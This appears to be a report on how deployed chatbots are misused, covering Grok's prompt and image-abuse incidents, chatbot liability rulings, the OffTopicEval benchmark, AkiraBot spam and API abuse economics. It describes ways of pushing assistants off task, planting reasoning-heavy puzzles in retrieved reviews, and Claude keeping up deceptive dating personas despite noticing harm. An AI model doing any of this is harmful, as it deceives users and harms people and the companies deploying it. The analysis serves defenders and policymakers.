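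The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update mistakenly put outdated instructions in Grok's system prompt. These told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and led it to match the tone and context of the posts it was answering. xAI took Grok offline for a time and removed the instructions. The new prompt also told Grok not to engage directly with users when it detected attempts to manipulate or provoke it.

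One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether the same messages would have got the same replies the day before the update, when X already had plenty of provocateurs. If the behaviour began with the new instructions and ended when xAI removed them, the configuration was the main cause. This holds even where a user was trying to provoke the assistant, because an assistant told to match the tone of a thread will copy the tone of whoever started it.

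This relies on the account of xAI, which had an interest in blaming neither the model nor the people who decide what Grok should be like. The Decoder was sceptical, noting that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Musk had presented Grok as a political counterweight to models like ChatGPT. Grok had also engaged in Holocaust denial after an earlier update, on 14 May. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks on changes to Grok's prompts. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked what those checks were. The checks did not stop the outdated instructions from reaching Grok in July.

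Sometimes an assistant does damage without any provocation or harmful change to its instructions. In 2025, customers of the programming tool Cursor asked why they were being logged out when they switched devices. The company's support assistant replied that this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed, and Fortune reported that a wave of cancellations followed.

### When the company has to answer for it

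The best-known ruling on chatbot promises also concerns an honest customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims made after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

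- Air Canada owed him a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- he reasonably relied on it;
- he lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one page of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

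The part about the website also applies to a user who sets a trap, because the chatbot belongs to the company whoever is typing. The part about reliance mostly doesn't apply, because someone who has just persuaded an assistant to agree with every proposal can't reasonably believe that the dealer wants to sell him a car for a dollar. The British shopper has a slightly better case, since shops do give discounts, but he spent an hour raising the discount and went ahead after the checkout had rejected the code. He also got his deposit back, so it's hard to see what he lost.

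Hinojosa reaches a stronger conclusion through the law of agency. A business can be bound by an agent's *apparent authority*, which is the power a reasonable customer would think the agent has because of the business's own conduct, even if the business never granted it. She argues that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official support role has such authority, and that a standard disclaimer should not cancel it. The business chose the chatbot and can supervise it, while a customer has no way to check which of its promises are authorised. Her argument is persuasive for someone in Moffatt's position. But the doctrine depends on what a reasonable customer would believe, and Hinojosa concedes that the shopper's conduct makes his case more straightforward.

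Haggling alone does not make a customer dishonest. In 2026 an assistant called Quinn offered a man named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 by text when he was selling his car back to BMW Toronto. He asked for $28,000 "for the hell of it", in the words of The Autopian, and Quinn allegedly replied that this sounded reasonable. A salesperson soon called to withdraw the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had confused the amount he still owed on his loan with a purchase price. The dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, and no court ruled on the matter. A better test of dishonesty is whether the customer knew, or should have known, that the company would never honour the answer.

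Two German rulings from 2026 go further than *Moffatt*. In the first, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Both were doctors, but neither had completed the specialist training. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no such error, and that people know AI makes mistakes. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments and held that the answers were the company's own commercial acts. The court found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint. Each culpable repetition can cost the company up to €250,000.

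The court applied unfair competition law, which covers statements likely to mislead consumers even if no particular customer has lost money. A user's motives might therefore matter less than they did in *Moffatt*. But the judges expressly left open whether a company is also responsible for wrong answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions to this chatbot had been neutral. The judgment was also not final. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

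In June another German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, and they welcome this kind of accountability. Together the rulings make it risky for a company to blame its software for misleading an honest person. They don't settle what a company owes a dishonest person, and a company that would win in court may still pay to end the publicity.

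### Do assistants stay on their assigned task?

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each model 21 roles, such as scheduling medical appointments or helping bank customers. The system prompts listed what the assistant should and should not do, told it how to resist prompt injection, and included a standard reply for off-topic requests with examples.

Each assistant then received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones in English. The off-topic questions came from a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In a second round, a language model had rewritten each of them to look like business for that particular assistant while still asking for the same information. The researchers also ran the test in Chinese and Hindi. Their combined score is

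S = 2AR / (A + R)

where A is the percentage of legitimate questions the assistant accepted and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. These are English results, in percent except for the score:

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
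| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

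The best commercial models of 2025 did well, and companies can now buy newer ones. The cheaper models that a shop might choose for a support chat did much worse, and the combined score makes some of them look better than they are. Mistral ranks above Qwen, but it refused to help more than a quarter of the people who asked legitimate questions, which most shops would find unacceptable.

Once an assistant has answered one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues tested this on an assistant for a personnel department by sending a disguised question they knew the model would answer, then another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6 to 53 percent for plain questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 percent for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones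 fell from 93 to 29 percent. This fits how the British shopper got from 25 percent to 80. The researchers found another disguise that got two high-scoring models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to answer programming questions outside their roles.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and might fail in more serious ways, as Air Canada's did. The Air Canada comparison is a stretch because that chatbot was answering the sort of question it was there to answer, as were Aesthetify's and BMW Toronto's. A perfect score on *OffTopicEval* would have prevented none of those three cases. The benchmark is more relevant to DPD's poem and the Chevrolet dealer's free general chatbot.

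*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to support work. It gives an assistant a written policy and tools, then has it talk to simulated customers who react differently to being refused. Each conversation lasts for up to 24 assistant messages. In 71 of the 132 cases, the assistant must approve or refuse by rule, and in 34 it must pass the customer to somebody else. In 12, the customer misremembers a fact that the company's records contradict. Five depend on whether the customer keeps pushing. A test like this can penalise an assistant both for giving in and for refusing something the policy allows.

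### What the remedies cost honest customers

The easiest way to limit topics is through the prompt. Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each customer message, telling the model to return to its system prompt. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 percent, while acceptance of legitimate ones fell only from 99.6 to 98.3 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37 to 94 percent, but acceptance of legitimate ones fell from 97 to 57 percent. In Hindi, Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 67 to 19 percent.

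Suppose a shop receives 10,000 questions a day, 50 of them disguised attempts to take the assistant off topic. With Flash-Lite, the reminder would prevent about 28 off-topic answers but refuse almost 4,000 more legitimate questions. With GPT-5, it would prevent about 5 and refuse about 85 more. The other method tested, in which the model first restates the question in its shortest form, led Flash-Lite to refuse fewer legitimate questions. It still accepted 82 percent of them and refused 71 percent of the disguised ones. A company has to measure these effects on its own model and in its customers' languages, because the same sentence in a prompt can block very few legitimate questions or a large share of them.

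Keyword filters have a similar drawback. In January 2025 Virgin Money apologised to a customer after its chatbot scolded them for using the bank's own name, which it apparently treated as an insult (Fortune, 2025). Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false answers with a prompt instruction and a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist. But the company had also advertised staff doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the filter would stop the chatbot from accurately calling them specialists. Classifiers based on meaning can avoid some of these mistakes, though they make others.

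Using a smaller general model doesn't confine an assistant to the company's business. In *OffTopicEval*, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused only 19 percent of plain off-topic questions and 1 percent of disguised ones. It had less knowledge than the large version and was also worse at declining when it should. A system that only picks from 200 answers written by staff can't produce an insult that staff didn't write, but it will fail customers whose problem those answers don't cover.

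Fixed answers work best for the few subjects on which a mistake costs money, such as prices, refunds and professional qualifications. The model can identify the question, and the shop's software can then insert the approved text or current price without letting the model reword it. Honest customers lose little, because they don't need a conversation to learn a price. Only the software should be able to create discounts. The British shop's checkout worked this way, so the owner was left with an angry customer instead of a loss of thousands of pounds. A fixed answer can still be wrong if nobody updates it, and the model may misidentify the customer's question.

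For decisions that require judgment, the company can hand the customer over to staff. BMW Toronto now leaves buy-back offers to humans, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). The customer waits longer, and the dealership pays staff for some of the work the assistant was supposed to do. The delay and expense are small relative to a car worth tens of thousands of dollars, but few shops could afford to have staff answer every question about a pair of boots.

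## Using a product to mass-produce harmful content

A spammer needs thousands of usable answers from an assistant, rather than the single bad answer a prankster needs. Each of those thousands may look ordinary in a chat log. Most of the people harmed are outsiders who receive the messages or appear in the pictures, and many have never used the product.

### How a content operation works

Suppose a swindler wants to sell worthless search-ranking services to small shops. He first uses software to collect the addresses of shop websites. He then writes a template for the sales message, with gaps for the shop's name and trade. For each shop, his software sends the model the template and some text from the shop's site, and the model writes a message that mentions the shop's handmade candles or dog grooming. Another program delivers the message through the shop's contact form or support chat. A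 log records which sites accepted it, so the swindler can see which methods to keep using.

The model only writes the content. Spammers had software for the other steps long before language models existed, and those steps still take most of the effort.

### Why varied text gets past filters

A simple spam filter stores a fingerprint of each known spam message and blocks exact copies. A better one looks for partial copies by comparing short runs of words. If A and B are the sets of five-word sequences in two messages, their overlap is

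J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 40-word message contains 36 such sequences. If a spammer changes only the shop's name, a single word in the middle, five sequences change and 31 stay the same. The two messages together contain 41 distinct sequences, so J is 31/41, or 76 percent, and the filter can easily tell that they came from one template. If a model rewrites the whole message for each shop, J may be zero. A report from the first shop then doesn't help the filter recognise the message sent to the second.

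Varying the wording of a sales pitch defeats the simplest spam filters, but not all of them. A scammer still has to tell people where to buy, so a filter can look for the link. It can also use a classifier that judges meaning, which can recognize an unwanted sales pitch however he words it.

### What 100,000 messages cost

Let N be the number of messages, a the tokens the model reads for each one, b the tokens it writes, and P_in and P_out the prices per million tokens. The model cost is

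C = N · (a · P_in + b · P_out) / 1,000,000

At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, generating 100,000 messages would cost $525, or about half a cent each. This assumes that each call reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and website text ($300 in total) and writes 150 tokens, or about 110 words ($225 in total). A small model at a twentieth of those prices would cost about $26.

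Writing the messages by hand, at three minutes each, would take a person 5,000 hours. But most spammers sent everyone the same text, which costs nothing to write, so for them the $525 is an extra expense. It pays off only if the varied messages get through more often or persuade more people.

The operator has other costs too. They need accounts with a model provider, and replacements when the provider closes them. To deliver the messages, they need web domains, internet addresses that don't all appear to belong to the same sender, and often a paid service to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. If only one message in five arrives, the model cost per delivered message rises to 2.6 cents. Replies add to that cost because the model has to answer them, and in a long conversation it has to reread the earlier messages each time.

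### AkiraBot

*AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes an operation much like the swindler's. Its software took text from each target's website and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write a message based on it. The instructions described the model as an assistant for writing marketing messages, so a single request looked like ordinary business use. The bot first targeted shops built with Shopify and later added sites on Wix, GoDaddy and Squarespace, as well as support chat windows.

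The spam harmed small business owners, who had to deal with it and might fall for the offer. According to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam*, the scheme charged about $30 a month and promised to put a site on Google's front page. How many people paid is unknown. SentinelLABS also suspected the operator of inventing some of the services' five-star reviews, though it couldn't be certain.

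The researchers found archives of the bot's code and logs, with files dating back to September 2024. They counted more than 420,000 targeted domains across all the logs. The January 2025 logs listed over 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures. Those successes amount to 19 percent of all targeted domains, or 88 percent of the successes and failures listed in January. A success means that the bot got its message onto the site, though the owner may have deleted it unread.

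SentinelLABS thought the varied text probably helped the messages get past spam filters. This can't be confirmed from the logs, because there was no fixed message to compare against. The operator had also put a lot of work into defeating CAPTCHAs and disguising the bot's traffic, which could account for much of the success.

The links varied far less than the text. SentinelLABS published 34 domains used to sell the services, which works out to an average of more than 2,300 successfully spammed sites per domain. It called these domains the easiest thing to block, although the operator kept changing them.

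OpenAI told SentinelLABS that it had disabled the API key involved and was looking for associated assets to disable. SentinelLABS did not report that the key was stolen, so the operator may have paid OpenAI its usual fee, and OpenAI's known losses are an investigation and some bad publicity. Disabling a key stops the calls made with it, but the operator still has the target list and the delivery software. SentinelLABS expected the campaign to continue evolving.

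### A dating service staffed by Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an unnamed China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them in conversations with users. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The apps targeted users in the United States, who bought coins in the app to pay for more matches and messages.

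About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow. They did what Claude could not, such as appearing live on video to reassure a suspicious user. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies for them to choose from. The studio's software also recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, which gave the operators feedback on their deception.

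The figures work out to at most 94 messages from Claude per user. If the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 50 for each message, the two weeks would cost about $16,000 at the prices used above, or 64 cents per user. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours could send 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match Claude's output.

Claude's safety training did not stop the scheme. The studio's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed that the user was paying under a false impression. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still answered as the persona.

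The users lost money and confided in someone who did not exist. Anthropic gives no figure for their losses or its own. The studio reached Claude mainly through access resellers, so it is unclear how much of its use was paid for at Anthropic's normal price. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations. It banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and passed information to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Some of the apps were designed to hide features from app store reviewers. Anthropic does not report whether the stores have since removed those apps.

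### Grok's image edits

On X, anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. X provided both the image tool and the audience, so users didn't need separate software to distribute the images.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that requests to Grok surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

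To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to detect sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. It found 12,995 sexualised images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025) describes an earlier study by a third group, AI Forensics, of a separate set of 20,000 images.

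| Who counted | Dates of the images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of children | 0.5% | 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |

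The first two totals differ mostly because they count different things. CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so such pictures of women made up about 43 percent of all its images, close to the newspaper's 41 percent. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

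These figures don't count victims, because one person may appear in many images and the researchers could not tell from a picture whether its subject had consented. Musk's bikini picture, for example, would meet CCDH's definition. Musk has also been in a legal dispute with CCDH since he sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. But the three groups worked separately, and even the lowest estimate is very large.

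*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that three teenagers sued in Tennessee over sexual images, and that abusers had made those of one plaintiff from her school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Some existing images stayed up after X limited the tool. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

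### What X changed

Because Grok posted its answers in public, victims and researchers could see the abuse as it happened. On 8 or 9 January, X first restricted image generation to paying users, and Conger and colleagues reported that this significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to Futurism.

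After the restrictions took effect, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule against particular clothes is easy to write, but the people in the photographs objected to any sexual use of their pictures. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June an investigation found explicit deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

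In the short term, X may have gained more than it lost. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The damage to the company so far is mainly legal and could still grow.

### Regulators and lawsuits

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in that case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The case therefore leaves out the private images, which came from xAI's app and website. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If X broke the law, it could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

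The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

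EU bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before selling a system in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The rule therefore covers general products like Grok as well as apps made specifically to generate nude images of people. Enforcement may be patchy, since 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law more than enforcement of the old one.

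The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, its owner SpaceX and the AI subsidiary formerly called xAI on 23 November. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports that Virginia alleges the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends offenders and reports them to the police. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the subsidiary had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

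The two sides disagree about whether this was misuse of the product. If Virginia is right, many users were doing roughly what the company had hoped they would, and the fault is largely in the design. The company's account is hard to reconcile with the first days of January, when its owner was promoting such pictures and anyone on X could see the requests. But the company clearly prohibited child abuse material, and users who deliberately made it are responsible whatever the company intended.

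### Cheaper abuse or more of it

One view is that models mainly make old kinds of abuse cheaper. AkiraBot fits this view. SentinelLABS found a spam comment from 2023 linked to the bot's templates, which suggests that the business was running before GPT-4o mini existed. Sexual deepfakes are not new either. The forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

But if the cost of each message falls far enough, new groups of victims can become worth targeting. Suppose one shop in 5,000 buys a month of the $30 service. At three minutes a message, a person would have to write for 250 hours to make that sale, so nobody would write individually to florists. At about half a cent each, generated messages would cost about $26 per sale. Delivery costs could easily exceed the remaining $4, but a cheaper model or a customer who stays for a second month would make the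 scheme worthwhile.

The evidence on whether models make each attempt more successful is much weaker. Neither AkiraBot's logs nor Anthropic's figures include a comparison group that received fixed messages or talked only to humans. The figure of 94 messages per user counts the messages the personas sent, not the replies they got, so it is weak evidence that they held people's attention. The studio still paid real people for a quarter of its profiles, which suggests that Claude alone was not convincing enough.

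How harmful content is distributed can matter more than how it is written. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that users in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures, but they reached users through Meta's advertising system. Meta can still contest the findings.

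The best measurement of a change in reach comes from Grok. Its output grew fourteenfold within days, probably because Musk's post advertised a newly released feature that was free, easy to use and public. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said that earlier undressing tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. The number of images fell when X put the feature behind a paywall, even though people who wanted such pictures could still get them elsewhere.

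## Automated use beyond what the product was built or priced for

A shop can afford a free assistant because most customers ask a few short questions and leave. The shop pays for every token, so one script can run up a larger bill in a day than all the shop's customers do in a year. Subscriptions have a similar weakness, since the customer pays a fixed fee while the provider's costs grow with use.

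### What a request costs

As with the spam messages, a request costs its input tokens times the input price plus its output tokens times the output price. At the same illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, a support chat with 1,500 tokens in and 300 out costs 0.9 cents, so a shop whose assistant handles 2,000 chats a day pays $18 a day. If someone writes a script that sends the assistant one programming task a second, day and night, the shop also pays for 86,400 tasks a day. With 8,000 tokens in and 4,000 out, each task costs 8.4 cents, which adds about $7,260 a day.

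The script sends 43 times as many requests as the customers do, and each one costs about nine times as much. A company that only counts requests will miss the higher cost of each one.

Long conversations also cost more than they appear to, because the model rereads the earlier messages at every turn. If each turn adds *u* tokens, then after *n* turns the model has read a total of

u · n(n + 1) / 2

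tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn, ten turns come to 55,000 tokens, or 17 cents of input. A hundred turns come to 5.05 million tokens, or $15.15, so ten times as many turns cost about 92 times as much. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which narrows the gap.

### Free programming help from Chipotle

In March 2026, developers found that Pepper, the chat assistant that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer programming questions and write Python code. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reports that a developer, Maksim Soltan, then worked out how the chat window communicated with the company's servers and published software that let other programs use the same connection. He called it "free inference via fast food" (inference means running a model). Rob Dezendorf, a technologist, then built the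 connection into OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and named the result ChipotlAI Max.

This second step affects cost far more than the first. Someone who types questions into a chat window has to read each answer and copy out the code, while a programming agent calls the model again after every step of its work without waiting for anyone to type.

It isn't clear which system answered the programmers. Wright says that Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on a conversation system called Amelia, unlike many newer assistants, which are built on ChatGPT. A system that only follows an ordering script could not write new Python, so if the developers' accounts are right, a general language model must have handled at least some of the messages. Chipotle quickly changed the product to cut off this access, which suggests that it was real.

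The activity probably cost Chipotle little. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Wright that it did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. ChipotlAI Max had 824 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by early June, but a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone ran the software.

The lawyers Wright interviewed thought it highly unlikely that using Pepper this way broke the federal computer fraud statute, because anyone can use the assistant for free. Joseph DeMarco, one of the lawyers, compared it to taking too many free samples at Costco. But Chipotle's terms of use forbid altering its services beyond what their intended purpose requires, so the company could sue for breach, though it would struggle to prove much damage. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to the assistants of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia,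 because the instructions are evidence of intent and give more companies a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Wright that it's "definitely not legal."

### Getting more than a flat fee's worth

A provider sets a flat monthly fee expecting most subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused. Anthropic's Max plan, for example, costs $200 a month. At the illustrative prices, $200 would buy about 2,380 of the script's programming tasks through the API, or 79 a day. A script that sent one task a minute for thirty days would use $3,629 worth, about eighteen times the fee, if the plan's limits allowed it. The provider would lose less than that, because API prices normally include a margin over the cost of running the model.

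Resellers exploit the same gap. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes "APImaxxing", in which a reseller divides one $200 plan among several customers and gives each an hourly quota of tokens. None of them has to use the plan heavily, because the reseller finds enough customers to use nearly all of the allowance. The plan's price was based on the assumption that subscribers would leave much of their allowance unused.

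Tighter limits would make this less profitable, but they would also affect programmers who work long hours on one plan. How much usage a provider allows depends on its computing capacity as well as on abuse. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude alongside a deal with SpaceX that would give Anthropic more capacity.

### Questions that are expensive to answer

Someone can run up a company's bill with fewer requests by making each one expensive. One way is to ask questions that require long reasoning, since providers usually charge for hidden reasoning as output. Suppose a customer's question to the shop costs 0.9 cents, as before. A puzzle of the same length might lead the model to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply. That request would cost 31 cents, 34 times as much.

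A limit on message length would not prevent this attack, because the puzzle is short. The shop also cannot easily reject difficult questions, because some honest customers have complicated problems. If the assistant retrieves product reviews, an attacker could plant a puzzle in a review without using the chat, and it could trigger the same long reasoning when other customers ask about that product.

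A limit on output is more effective. If the shop limits reasoning and answer to 1,000 tokens combined, the puzzle can cost no more than 2 cents. A shop that answers questions about boots loses little from this, and it could also use a cheaper model that doesn't reason at length. A company that sells help with advanced mathematics can't do either, because its customers are paying for long reasoning.

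### Why a limit on requests is not enough

Many services limit use with an algorithm called a *token bucket*. The tokens in the name are permits and have nothing to do with pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B credits and refills at r credits per second. When a request arrives, the software checks whether the bucket holds enough credits to pay for it. If so, it subtracts them and lets the request through, and otherwise it rejects the request or makes it wait. In any period of t seconds, an account can therefore spend at most

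B + r · t

credits. B determines how large a sudden burst can be, and r determines how much the account can use over the long run.

This works very well against a sudden flood. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes, or about 1,670 a second. If each request used one credit, a bucket of 60 credits that refilled at one per second would have let through at most 180.

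The same bucket would not stop the script at the shop, which sends exactly one request a second. It would let through all 86,400 requests a day, and the bill would still be $7,260. The shop could lower the request limit, but a customer's 1,800-token chat would still count the same as the script's 12,000-token task.

It is better to charge one credit per text token. Suppose each visitor gets a bucket of 20,000 credits that refills at 10,000 an hour. A customer could have eleven average chats in a row without hitting the limit. The script could complete only 21 tasks in its first day, which would cost the shop $1.76. Since output costs five times as much as input in this example, the shop could also charge five credits for each output token. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, but the software can set aside enough credits for the longest answer allowed and return the unused ones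 afterwards.

The shop can also cap its total spending at, say, $50 a day. This limits the loss, but the script would use up $50 in about ten minutes, and honest customers would then get no answers until the next day. An attacker could therefore use the cap to shut the assistant down. A total cap works best as a backup to limits on each visitor.

Per-visitor limits depend on identifying each visitor. A free chat may have only an IP address and a browser session to identify someone by, and even a company that requires accounts may check only an email address. At 21 tasks a day per identity, the script would need more than 4,000 identities to return to its original volume, and operators of large campaigns have had that many.

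### Thousands of accounts, each within its limit

At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. At that rate, a limit of one request per second would not have affected them. Sending 860 a day is not suspicious by itself either, because a programmer's agent can call the model hundreds of times in a working day.

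Other campaigns spread their requests even more thinly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises Anthropic's figures, including those in its June letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba. The averages below come from those figures.

| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per day | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
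| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | about 25,000 | 640,000 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | 20,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | almost 30,000 | under 6 |

All these averages except the peak are based on every account being active throughout. If Anthropic closed many of the accounts early, the others must have sent more requests than these averages. But even ten times Moonshot's average is fewer than 60 requests a day, which an ordinary subscriber might send.

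Lowering the limit makes such a campaign more expensive without stopping it. Let *a* be the price of a fake account, *L* the number of days it lasts before the provider closes it, and *q* the number of requests it can send per day. The accounts then add

a / (q · L)

to the cost of each request. If an account costs $5 and lasts five days, 860 requests a day add about a tenth of a cent to each. Suppose the provider cut the limit to 100 a day. The operator would need 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send 3 million requests, and the accounts would add one cent per request. That is still small compared with the 8.4 cents the script's programming tasks would cost at the provider's prices. Meanwhile, honest programmers would reach the limit before lunch.

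Operators also make their accounts look unrelated. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and *residential proxies*, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

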